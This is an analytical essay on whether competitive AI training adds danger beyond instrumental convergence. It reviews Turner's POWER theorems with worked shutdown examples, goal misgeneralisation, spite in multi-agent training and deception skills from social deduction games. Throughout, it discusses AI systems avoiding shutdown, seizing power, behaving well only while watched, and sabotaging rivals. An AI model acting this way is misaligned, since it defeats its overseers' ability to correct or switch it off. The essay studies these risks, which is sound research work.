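# Does training AI to compete with humans add risk beyond instrumental convergence?

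## What the question compares

Competitive training rewards an AI system for outperforming a person or another AI, while cooperative training rewards it for helping others or for achieving a shared result. Competitive training seems more dangerous, since a system that has learned to beat people might well go on trying to beat them. But instrumental convergence, a claim central to much writing on AI risk, holds that power is useful for almost any goal. If so, a system trained to help may have much the same reason to seek power as one trained to win, and competition may add no danger of its own.

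The simplest version of the question compares two equally capable AI systems, one trained to beat humans and the other to help them. Both can make long plans and identify what money, computers and influence would let them do. The question is which system is more likely to dominate people, meaning to hold lasting control over humans who can no longer correct or remove it, and why. The comparison assumes equal ability to isolate the effect of goals. In practice, a change of training alters a system's abilities as well as its goals, and a more capable system is more dangerous with almost any bad goal.

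### Goals and instrumental convergence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. A person who wants to hear a concert may want a train ticket to get there, but will lose interest in the ticket if a friend offers a lift.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power and money would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob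 banks.

The argument about the chess robot doesn't depend on rivalry, although the robot appears competitive. A robot that wanted only to compose chess problems would have the same reasons to avoid being unplugged and to acquire computers. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) bluntly extended the argument to goals in general: "I don't care what the goal is". But his remedy includes building systems with cooperative goals, alongside laws and enforcement, so he did think the choice of goal could change the outcome.

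Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual definition: attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including calculating the digits of pi forever. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that most of the proposed convergent goals can be grouped as power, which ordinarily means the ability to get what one wants across many possible goals. Since Bostrom's paper, several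 researchers have proved theorems that formalize the idea.

Bostrom's definition is weaker than its popular summaries. It covers many agents but not all, since a system whose goal was to do nothing would gain little from wealth. Under the definition, these agents have a reason to seek power, but the strength of that reason is unspecified, so two agents can share it and still differ in how much they would risk for power. Bostrom also warned that rivals of similar strength complicate matters. If competitors already hold the accessible resources, a latecomer may have no opportunity to expand.

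Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, ties the instrumental convergence thesis to misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend and would not approve. He argues that a system that plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will by default tend to seek power in unintended ways. He adds that systems with good objectives also have uses for power, but their objectives can determine which ways of getting it are acceptable. A helper with exactly the goal its developers intended could therefore recognise that power is useful and still leave people in charge. Whether cooperative training produces such a helper is a separate question.

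### What training rewards and what a system comes to want

In reinforcement learning, developers run a system on a task, score the result, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score expresses the training objective, but the procedure does not guarantee that the system will adopt that objective as its final goal.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, make the gap precise by defining a "training-compatible goal set". This set contains every reward function (a rule that assigns a value to each state of the world) under which the trained agent takes the best available action in every situation it met in training. Usually many functions qualify. In the video game CoinRun, for example, training rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and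 "reach the end of the level" both fit that training perfectly. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

The feedback was correct, but the agent competently pursued something else in a new setting, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish it from reward misspecification, where the score favours the wrong behaviour. Their example of misspecification is a system that steered in circles in a boat-racing game to collect more points instead of winning the race.

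Both failures can occur whether an AI is trained to compete with people or to help them. Suppose developers train a program to beat people at chess. Its rewards are consistent with a desire to win chess games, a desire to outdo any opponent, and a desire for humans in particular to lose. Ordinary games cannot distinguish these desires, because every win for the program is also a loss for the human. A helper's rewards are likewise consistent with wanting the person to do well, wanting the task finished, and wanting the person to press the button that signals approval. A helper that wants the button pressed might do better by seizing it. Carlsmith mentions that a system could also come to value power intrinsically, because having power went along with good performance in training. Such a system would need no instrumental reason to seek power.

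Real systems also go through several kinds of training in turn, and training to compete will often be only one of them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) list the usual stages for frontier models: prediction on large bodies of data, fine-tuning on examples, human feedback, and tasks with checkable answers. They trained small agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, then trained some of them on a second target. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. Agents in mazes are very different from language models, but the result makes it unsafe to infer a system's goals from its most recent training alone.

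### Kinds of competitive training

AI researchers have long trained systems against opponents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) reports that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers. The word "competitive" covers several arrangements, and humans have a different role in each.

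The plainest case of training AI to compete with humans is a zero-sum game against them. In a two-player zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero (r₁ + r₂ = 0), so whatever one player gains the other loses. *KnightCap*, by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, describes a chess program that learned by playing on an internet chess server. The program received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and adjusted how it evaluated positions accordingly. In 308 games its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, the level of a human master. Some of its opponents were other programs, but when it played a human, its reward was the negative of the human's.

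In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes language models that learned by playing noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against continually improving versions of themselves. *GameSmith* (2026) extends the method to hundreds of game variants. No person loses anything during this training, though people may later lose to the trained system. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned an online strategy game through self-play, then won 189 of 256 games against the player the game's community considers its best ever. If self-play teaches a system to want to defeat its opponent, whether it would also want to defeat humans depends on how the training generalises.

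Developers can also select systems by their rank relative to others. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), language-model agents revise game-playing policies, test them against a fixed pool of rival policies, and keep the best version. An agent that studied replays of other players' matches climbed from 41st to 19th place in one game. The rivals in a fixed pool never change, but in a live tournament an agent could also rise by making its rivals worse.

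When AI competes for human approval, people are the judges. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a language model write pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts. They had a simulated audience of 20 personas choose between the two messages in each pair, then trained the model on the one the majority preferred. Each message therefore competed with another by the same model. The audience doesn't necessarily lose when one message wins, but a message can win by misleading the audience.

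### Cooperative training and the neutral case

Cooperative training varies as much. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines the cooperative setting as one in which all the agents share a reward, but the definition doesn't specify who belongs to the group. In the simulated football example in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), teammates share a reward that is the exact opposite of the other team's. A group of AIs could likewise cooperate perfectly with each other against people. In a comparison with a system trained to beat humans, a shared reward therefore matters mainly when humans share it too.

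A developer can instead reward a system for helping a particular person, but it is hard to specify what counts as help. One proposal, which Carlsmith credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a system that pursues people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, and uses people's behaviour as evidence about them.

Human feedback is the cheaper substitute. People rate or compare a system's outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer. Developers use it to make models helpful, so it usually counts as cooperative, but its mechanism is very close to that of El and Zou's contest for approval. It rewards help only to the extent that people prefer the outputs that actually help them. In one case Carlsmith cites, a system trained with human feedback on a grasping task learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

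The neutral case is a system trained alone on a task, such as a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, with no opponent to beat and no person to please. If a competitively trained system turned out more dangerous than a cooperatively trained one, competition might have added the danger, or cooperation might have removed some that any capable system would otherwise have had. Comparing both systems with the neutral case would help distinguish these explanations.

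### Four senses of "adding risk"

The claim that competitive training adds risk can mean any of the following:

- Attempt: the system is more likely to try to dominate humans.
- Success: an attempt at domination is more likely to work.
- Severity: domination, if it comes, is worse for humans.
- Visibility: the danger is easier for people to see.

Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe has separate premises, each with its own probability, for AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, for this growing into the disempowerment of humanity, and for that disempowerment being a catastrophe. The chance of domination is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the result by severity gives the expected harm. Visibility affects expected harm through the other factors, since developers who notice a hostile tendency may retrain the system or refuse to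 deploy it. If "more risk" means more visible risk, it can be good news, because competitive training might expose a danger that already existed.

One system can be more likely than another to attempt domination but less likely to achieve it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system trained to beat humans has a 2% chance of attempting domination and a system trained to help them has a 1% chance. People distrust the competitive system and watch it closely, so only a quarter of its attempts would succeed. They trust the helper with their accounts and infrastructure, so three quarters of its attempts would succeed. The chance of domination is then 0.5% for the competitive system and 0.75% for the helper. This can happen even if the two systems are equally capable, because people may give one more access than the other. Bales and colleagues point out that people may voluntarily hand power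 to systems that do useful work. Severity can also differ between systems that are equally likely to take control. If one takes control because it needs the land and energy that people use, and the other because it wants people to lose, life under them could be very different.

There are three main positions on the puzzle. The first is that competitive training adds little, because almost any ambitious final goal already gives a capable system enough reason to take power. The second is that competitive training can add a separate final goal of defeating others, or even of frustrating what they want (spite). Such a goal would give the system a reason to dominate even where power had no other use. The third is that instrumental convergence is too weak to make the two systems equally dangerous. This view can draw on Thorstad (2026), who argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*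 that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish the strong version that the case for catastrophic risk needs.

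## The case that competitive training adds little

A system trained to help people may have nearly as much reason to dominate them as a system trained to beat them, because power is useful to both. The argument for this view starts from two premises, draws an inference from them, and ends with a conclusion about competition:

1. Power helps an agent to achieve almost any final goal.
2. Cooperative training does not reliably produce exactly the goals that humans want.
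3. A capable system trained to cooperate will therefore often have a reason to take power from humans too.
4. So the competitive objective is not what creates the danger.

The argument concerns only how likely an AI is to try to dominate humans, not whether the attempt would succeed or how severe it would be. It also compares competitive training with cooperative training, so competitive training could produce a very dangerous system and still add little risk if cooperative training would have produced one about as dangerous.

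### How a helpful task can lead to harm

In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. Stuart Russell replied with a toy example in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and it has a button that switches off a human. If there is any chance that the human will switch the agent off, the agent's best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though it has "no hatred, no desire for power".

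Suppose there is a probability p that the human will switch the agent off before it delivers the coffee. The agent succeeds with probability 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and with probability 1 if it presses it, so pressing raises its chance of success by p. Any p above zero is enough reason to press, because pressing carries no penalty and the agent's reward doesn't depend on what happens to the human. If delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and pressing the button subtracts c, the agent will press only when p is greater than c. Russell's example shows that an agent can have a reason to harm people without any rivalry, but the strength of that reason depends on the circumstances.

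Someone who asks for coffee also wants not to be harmed in the process, so an agent that cares only about the coffee has learned the wrong goal. The argument depends on cooperative training making mistakes of this kind. One reason to expect them is that a helper's rewards are consistent with many goals besides the intended one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why further training might not correct the mistake. A system with a misaligned goal could predict that its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour, and behave well while they are watching. Training would then reward the good behaviour and reinforce the misaligned goal behind it. This could happen as easily to a system trained to help people as to one trained to play chess.

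A helper with an imperfect goal does not necessarily have a reason to take power. People's goals are imperfect too, and few people want to rule the world. Thorstad makes this point central to his criticism of instrumental convergence. Defenders of the argument reply that the usefulness of power doesn't depend on the details of a goal, so most mistaken goals will give a helper reason to seek it. Several researchers have tried to prove a version of that reply.

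### POWER and open options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal. The agent is optimal, meaning it always follows a plan with the highest possible expected total reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent values future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ.

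In this model, an agent has power to the extent that it could do well under many different reward functions. The formal measure is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R is a reward function. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would expect from s onwards if R were its reward function. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by a probability distribution the researcher chooses. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total over future steps into an average per step. Without it, the total could grow without limit as γ approached 1.

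The simplest case is an agent that has shut down. It stays in one state forever and receives the same reward r at every step, so V* is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. If r is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the POWER of the shut-down state is 1/2. This is above zero, even though the agent can do nothing, because some reward functions assign that state a high reward.

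Turner and colleagues' first main result is that states with more options have more POWER for most goals. One state has at least as many options as another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, after some relabelling of states. "Most" is defined by considering every way of reassigning a goal's rewards among the states. For any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, at least as many of these reassignments give more POWER to the state with more options as give more to the other state.

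The second result is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions that lead to separate parts of the world, and the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after the other. Then the action with more futures is optimal for most goals, in the same counting sense. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends in a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most are nothing like the game's score. Researchers often model shutdown as a state with no exit too, so the same reasoning applies to an agent that people can turn off.

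These results are not true by definition, because the optimal action does not always lead to the state with more POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER is an average over many possible goals. An agent with one particular goal may have no use for the extra options, and the more powerful state is a detour if the agent already has a direct route to what it wants.

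### A worked shutdown example

A small example lets us calculate how strong the tendency is. An agent can shut down, which leads to one end state, or continue to a junction where it chooses among n other end states. It stays forever in the end state it reaches. Each end state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The agent does not discount the future, so only the end state matters.

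There are n + 1 end states in total, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/(n + 1). The expected reward of the best live state takes one more step. All n live rewards fall below a value x with probability xⁿ, so the best of them exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ. Integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives

1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

This is also the agent's POWER at the junction.

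| | n = 2 | n = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that shutdown is best | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Probability that going on is best | 2/3 | 9/10 |
| POWER of the shut-down state | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| POWER of the junction (expected best live reward) | 2/3 | 9/10 |

The probability that going on is best equals the POWER of the junction only because the rewards are uniformly distributed. With another continuous distribution, by symmetry, shutdown would still be best with probability 1/(n + 1), but the expected reward would change.

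The example shows why competition might add little. With nine live options, 90% of goals already favour avoiding shutdown. If competitive training gave the agent a further motive to avoid it, that motive could change the decision for at most the other 10%. With 99 live options, it could change the decision for at most 1%. An agent with many options would nearly always have a reason to stay on, whatever its training taught it to want.

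### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real systems are not optimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. The condition applies to any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some way of shuffling the setting always turns a choice from the first set into a choice from the second.

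They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has three possible outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, which gives six settings. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so an agent that picks the highest value survives in four of the six. More generally, suppose that n different shuffles each turn every setting that leads to death into one that leads to survival, and that no two shuffles ever produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. This result applies even to agents that are not optimal, but not to a procedure that ignores its setting and always chooses death.

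A training process is a procedure of this kind, since it takes a reward function and produces a trained system. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Suppose each item has its own fixed reward, which the agent receives if it holds the item at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If a competent training process produces an agent that stays in the first room, the key's reward must be larger than the sword's. Swapping the two rewards will then produce an agent that leaves.

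An older algorithm, DQN, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of these rewards, so swapping them achieves nothing. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can search the whole level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power. On this account, today's weaker agents are safe partly because they could not carry out a plan to stay switched on, even if it would serve their goals.

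A developer who can train the same model either to win negotiations or to help people with them has a retargetable training process, meaning one that accepts many different objectives. If most objectives lead to power-seeking, switching from winning to helping might make little difference. But the retargetability theorem gives only the proportion of settings (here, objectives) that lead to the larger set of outcomes. It does not identify them, so either winning or helping could be in the minority.

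As Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge, a capable training algorithm also does not necessarily produce a system that pursues the reward itself. Krakovna and Kramar address this by assuming that the agent learns one of the goals that fit its behaviour in training, which they call the training-compatible set. They then ask how many of those goals would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

In their model, the agent reaches a state it never visited in training, and from there it can't return to any familiar state. It can shut down and collect a single reward, or go on to any of n states that it can revisit indefinitely. All rewards are zero or positive, and the agent cares enough about the future for repeated visits to be worth more than one. The proof has three steps:

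- Take a compatible goal under which shutdown is best. The reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for any of the n other states, because the agent could collect those rewards repeatedly.
- Swap the shutdown reward with the reward for one of the n states. The agent can now collect the high reward again and again by going on, so it no longer shuts down.
- The swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training, so the new goal fits the training data exactly as well as the old one.

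Each goal that leads the agent to choose shutdown therefore has n counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown, and no two shutdown-choosing goals share a counterpart. So at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if n is 9.

The calculation does not use the training reward, so the figure is the same whether developers trained the agent to defeat people at chess or to help them with their accounts. This is the most direct formal support for the view that competitive training adds little. But the equality follows from two assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list as simplifications: training selects a goal at random from the compatible set, and the new situation does not overlap with the old ones. Together, these assumptions mean that training has no influence on which unfamiliar states the agent will value.

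The paper's own CoinRun example suggests that training does influence how an agent values unfamiliar states, since the agent kept running to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. An agent that valued unfamiliar states arbitrarily would have been very unlikely to act so purposefully. Similarly, a chess program that had learned to want humans to lose might value new states in which humans lose, while a helper that had learned to want people to do well might value new states in which they do well. If goals carry over like this, the two agents could treat people very differently in new situations, even though both goals would fit the theorem's definition of training-compatible.

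### Direction, size and the choice of goal

The theorems support the claim that most goals give an agent an incentive to keep its options open under both kinds of training, but the strength of that incentive can differ. In the shutdown example, suppose one goal assigns a reward of 0.50 to shutdown and 0.51 to the best state in which the agent keeps running, while another assigns 0.05 and 0.95. Both goals favour avoiding shutdown, so a count of goals would not distinguish them. But if avoiding shutdown reduced the reward by even 0.02, perhaps because people might notice and retaliate, only the agent with the second goal would still do it.

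The effect of such a cost is easy to work out for the whole range of goals. Let c be the cost of avoiding shutdown, on the same scale as the rewards. The agent now goes on only if the best live reward exceeds the shutdown reward by more than c. The share of goals for which this is true is

1 − c − (1 − cⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1)

When c is zero, this reduces to the earlier n/(n + 1). When c is 0.25, the share falls from 67% to 42% with two live options, and from 90% to 65% with nine. With nine options, a further motive to avoid shutdown could then change the decision for up to 35% of goals, compared with 10% when c is zero. Competition therefore has little to add when power is easy to take, but much more when it is hard. Tarsney similarly argues that convergence results are most useful for predicting behaviour when agents have a chance of near-absolute power.

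Avoiding shutdown is also different from domination. The theorems have only one agent, and any humans are part of its environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge they have no formal account of when seeking POWER disempowers others. An agent might keep its options open by earning money or making itself useful.

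How much power an agent seeks probably also depends on the scope of its goal. An agent that only has to deliver one cup of coffee in the next five minutes would gain little from controlling a national electricity grid. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner argued that there was no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk on their own, without being prompted to pursue a large-scale task. If that is right, an AI trained to help and one trained to compete might both be fairly safe when their goals are equally narrow, and the difference in training would matter mainly for systems with ambitious goals.

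A more basic limitation is that developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight. They note that some reassignments may be much more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Both points are reasonable, but the second is about how hard training is, and counting possible goals cannot show that.

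The clearest exception is a system whose final goal includes human control, meaning that people can correct it and switch it off. Taking power from them would frustrate that goal. If people asked it to shut down, it would give shutdown a high reward, even if continuing to run left thousands of other options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* recognises a related exception for AI aligned with human interests, noting that people might want a robot mapmaker to prevent its own deactivation. Turner and colleagues also cite experiments with games in which agents that tried to increase a human player's influence over the game behaved helpfully, while agents that tried to reduce it behaved as adversaries.

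Anyone who thinks competitive training adds little must hold that cooperative training rarely produces goals that protect human control, or that such goals are hard to produce. It isn't enough for them to be rare among all possible goals. Most possible arrangements of words are nonsense, but writers produce sensible sentences because they don't choose words at random. Retargetability could even help, because developers who can aim a training process at many goals might be able to aim it at protecting human control.

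Cooperative training can fail in some ways and still leave a helper's respect for human control intact. For example, a helper might care far too much about tidy paperwork but still let its developers switch it off. Cooperative training would be about as dangerous as competitive training only if its typical mistakes weakened the helper's respect for human control about as often and as badly as training to win does.

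## The case that competitive training adds a motive to defeat others

An AI trained to compete with people might come to want them to lose. It would then have a further reason to take power, even if its instrumental reasons were no stronger than those of an AI trained to help. Instrumental convergence can't account for this motive, because it concerns only the means to an AI's final goals, while competitive training might change those goals.

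People can sometimes remove an AI system's instrumental reason for harming them by changing the circumstances, but a final goal of defeating people lasts as long as there is anyone to defeat. For example, one AI system might want to take an electricity grid from people to power its computers, while another might want to take it to defeat them. If engineers built a second grid for the first system, it would no longer have a reason to fight over the original. A second grid would not satisfy the other system, because people would be no closer to losing.

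Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, who research conflict between AI systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk, study a motive of this kind in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023). They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to stop other agents from getting what they want. An agent may be spiteful towards others in general, only towards those that have wronged it (vengefulness), or only towards members of a particular group.

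Wanting to win is slightly different from spite, which is wanting others not to get what they want. A player who wants only to rank above other people is content if they happily let it win, but a spiteful player is not. Competitive training could produce either goal, because opponents nearly always want to win, so beating them also denies them what they want.

### Four routes to spite

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways training could produce a spiteful goal. The one most closely tied to competition is that harming others may be what earns a high score. Suppose systems A and B are about to finish a game with 10 and 12 points, but A can give up 1 of its points to destroy 5 of B's. Doing so would put A ahead, 9 to 7.

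| A's choice | A's score | B's score | A's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave B alone | 10 | 12 | Second |
| Sabotage B | 9 | 7 | First |

Suppose system A can outrank system B only by sabotaging it, and loses a point by doing so. A developer who keeps the higher-ranked system will keep A only if it sabotages B, so selection by rank favours a system that wants its rivals to do badly. A developer who rewards A for its own points will instead train it to leave B alone, because sabotage lowers its score.

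Absolute scoring doesn't penalize a player for harming an opponent when the harm leaves the player's own score unchanged. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players can sometimes take 100 points from an opponent's score, undetected and without losing any points themselves. A player who cares about its rank always has a reason to do this, while one who cares only about its own points has none. Under absolute scoring, though, a player that did it anyway would score just as well as one that didn't, so training would not remove a spiteful tendency that came from another source.

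The incentive also depends on the number of rivals. With two entrants, a contest for rank is zero-sum. If A is second in a field of 41 and meets a random opponent, that opponent has only a 1 in 40 chance of being the leader, so sabotage will seldom improve A's place. Oesterheld notes that the incentive returns if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other.

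In a zero-sum game, absolute scoring does not protect against a motive to defeat others, because a high score for one player means a low score for the other.

Spite can also benefit an agent because of how others respond to it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. If a driver obviously doesn't mind crashing, others will swerve. Spite then works as a commitment device, a way of making a threat believable. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes how evolutionary theorists model this with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which players act on fixed preferences in the short run and the preferences that bring higher material payoffs spread over the long run. A training process could likewise select spite because it is useful, even though the resulting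 system would want to harm others as an end in itself.

For this to happen, opponents must be able to detect the spite. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection does not favour preferences about other players if nobody can observe them. The commitment route also needs a game in which opponents can give way to avoid a shared loss. A system playing a zero-sum game already does as much damage as it can, so a reputation for spite gives it no further advantage. But an assistant that negotiates on a user's behalf does face opponents who can give way, even though its developers might describe its training as cooperative.

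A system could also acquire spite by imitating people. If it learns from someone who often retaliates even when it leaves them worse off, a desire to retaliate will fit the examples well. People do behave like this. Macé and colleagues cite a review of revenge research in which players in economic games retaliated against partners they knew they would never meet again. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how much the other side's gain is their own loss, so imitating them could teach a system to see rivalry where there is none.

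Language models learn from human writing before they receive any other training, so they might show signs of spite without ever training to win. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) tested eight models for such signs. Each model allocated points between itself and a peer model, then had chances to revise its choice after learning who was ahead and what the peer had chosen. In one version, it could gain 5 points while its peer gained 7, gain 4 while the peer gained 1, gain 2 while the peer lost 2, or lose 1 while the peer lost 6. Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that penalised its peer even when they lowered its own score, while Mistral-Small-3.2 consistently cooperated. A Qwen model began cooperatively but, after an aggressive move, gave up 4 points to lower its peer's score.

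These choices show a willingness to give something up to make a rival worse off, but the set-up may have encouraged it. The models were told whether they were ahead or behind, so some may have assumed that the goal was to win. The eight models also differed in many ways besides any competitive training, so the results can't show where the tendency came from.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports behaviour that is harder to explain as a response to rivalry. In its public goods game, players contributed tokens to a common pot and could then pay to punish one another. Some models punished the highest contributors in the first round, before anyone could have wronged them. But this pattern reversed between model sizes and shifted considerably with the wording of the instructions. Taylor (2024), in *Measurement Research Agenda*, proposes that a system prefers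 a result only if, across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, it chooses actions it expects to produce that result. By that standard, a tendency to punish that depends on the wording would not qualify as spite.

The remaining route is a failure of generalisation. A system might learn to threaten permanent punishment for any betrayal, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. If the threat works, nobody betrays the system during training, so it never carries out the punishment and training never corrects the punishment's severity. Narrow training can also have wide effects. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans found in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* that a model trained to maximise its own payoff in one game became more selfish in others, although being selfish is different from wanting to harm others.

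The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* offers an explanation for such wide effects. It describes a persona as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a model's original training data, so training that reinforces one trait may bring out the others. If ruthless characters in human writing usually also enjoy their rivals' defeat, then rewarding a model for ruthless play might make it enjoy defeating rivals too. The agenda adds that this account is more likely to hold for training on instructions than for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Self-play on games is reinforcement learning of this kind, so the account may be weakest for the training that matters most here.

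Only the direct link between harm and reward requires competition. A commitment device can also emerge from bargaining, and imitation and failed generalisation can affect AIs trained to help. The case that competitive training adds a separate danger therefore rests mainly on the link between harm and reward, though competition may also strengthen tendencies that arose in the other ways.

### Two ways that spite does harm

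A spiteful agent is more willing to accept a conflict that destroys resources, because it minds the loss less and enjoys winning more. In a bargaining example with invented figures, two agents can divide 100 units of resources peacefully or fight over them. A fight destroys 40 units, and the winner takes the other 60. The stronger agent has a 3/4 chance of winning, so it expects 45 units from fighting and the weaker one expects 15. Any settlement that gives the stronger agent between 45 and 85 units is therefore better for both than a fight.

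Now suppose that the stronger agent subtracts s times its rival's share from the value of its own. It will accept a share x only if

x − s(100 − x) ≥ 45 − 15s, or x ≥ (45 + 85s)/(1 + s)

The stronger agent's minimum demand rises from 45 to about 58 with s = 1/2, and to 65 with s = 1. If the weaker agent is equally spiteful, it will insist on at least 35 when s = 1, so the only possible settlement is 65 to 35. Neither agent prefers that settlement to fighting, because each cares only about the difference between the two shares and doesn't count the 40 destroyed units as a loss. In practice, each side also has to guess what the other will accept, so negotiations are more likely to fail as the range of possible settlements narrows.

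Conflicts of this kind matter most to people when at least one side is acting for them. Macé and colleagues point out that if all the AI systems would ignore human interests anyway, a war between them would destroy little that people could have had. Spite could also prevent AI systems that serve people from allying to deter those that don't.

A spiteful agent may also hurt others when there is nothing to fight over. An indifferent system that had taken control might leave some people alone because harming them would waste effort. A system with slight concern for people might give them a tiny share of a vast supply of resources. A spiteful system would use resources to make their lives worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore says that if AI systems end up misaligned, it would rather they were indifferent than malicious. If competitive training produced spite, it would make AI domination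 more severe, even if it made an attempt no more likely.

### Skill without hostility

Competitive training could also make domination more likely without changing a system's goals. To beat an opponent, a player often has to work out what the opponent believes, conceal its own plans and respond to deception. These abilities would help a system that was trying to take power from people. If practice against opponents doubled a system's chance of success, it would double the chance of domination, even if the system were no more likely to try. A system that expects to succeed also has more reason to try.

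*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training could teach such skills. The researchers used games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players secretly belong to a hostile team and win by misleading everyone else. They trained one player at a time against fixed language models. When they rewarded only victory, results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88, where 1 would mean winning every time, then fell to about 0.38.

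More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a small model for identifying each Avalon player's team, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. It also became better at revising its judgement as evidence accumulated. After three days of discussion in Werewolf, its score for identifying the werewolves rose from about 0.34 to 0.75 out of 1. Models trained with other rewards learned to steer votes, though those gains depended more on how the researchers defined the reward.

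The experiment supports the claim that training can improve the skills needed to outmanoeuvre others, but it weakens the claim that competition is what teaches them. Rewarding victory often failed, while rewarding the ability to read other players succeeded, and a developer might use a similar reward to make an assistant more considerate. Training a helper is a less plausible reason to practise concealment, because an honest assistant should never need to hide its intentions from the people it is talking to, as a werewolf must.

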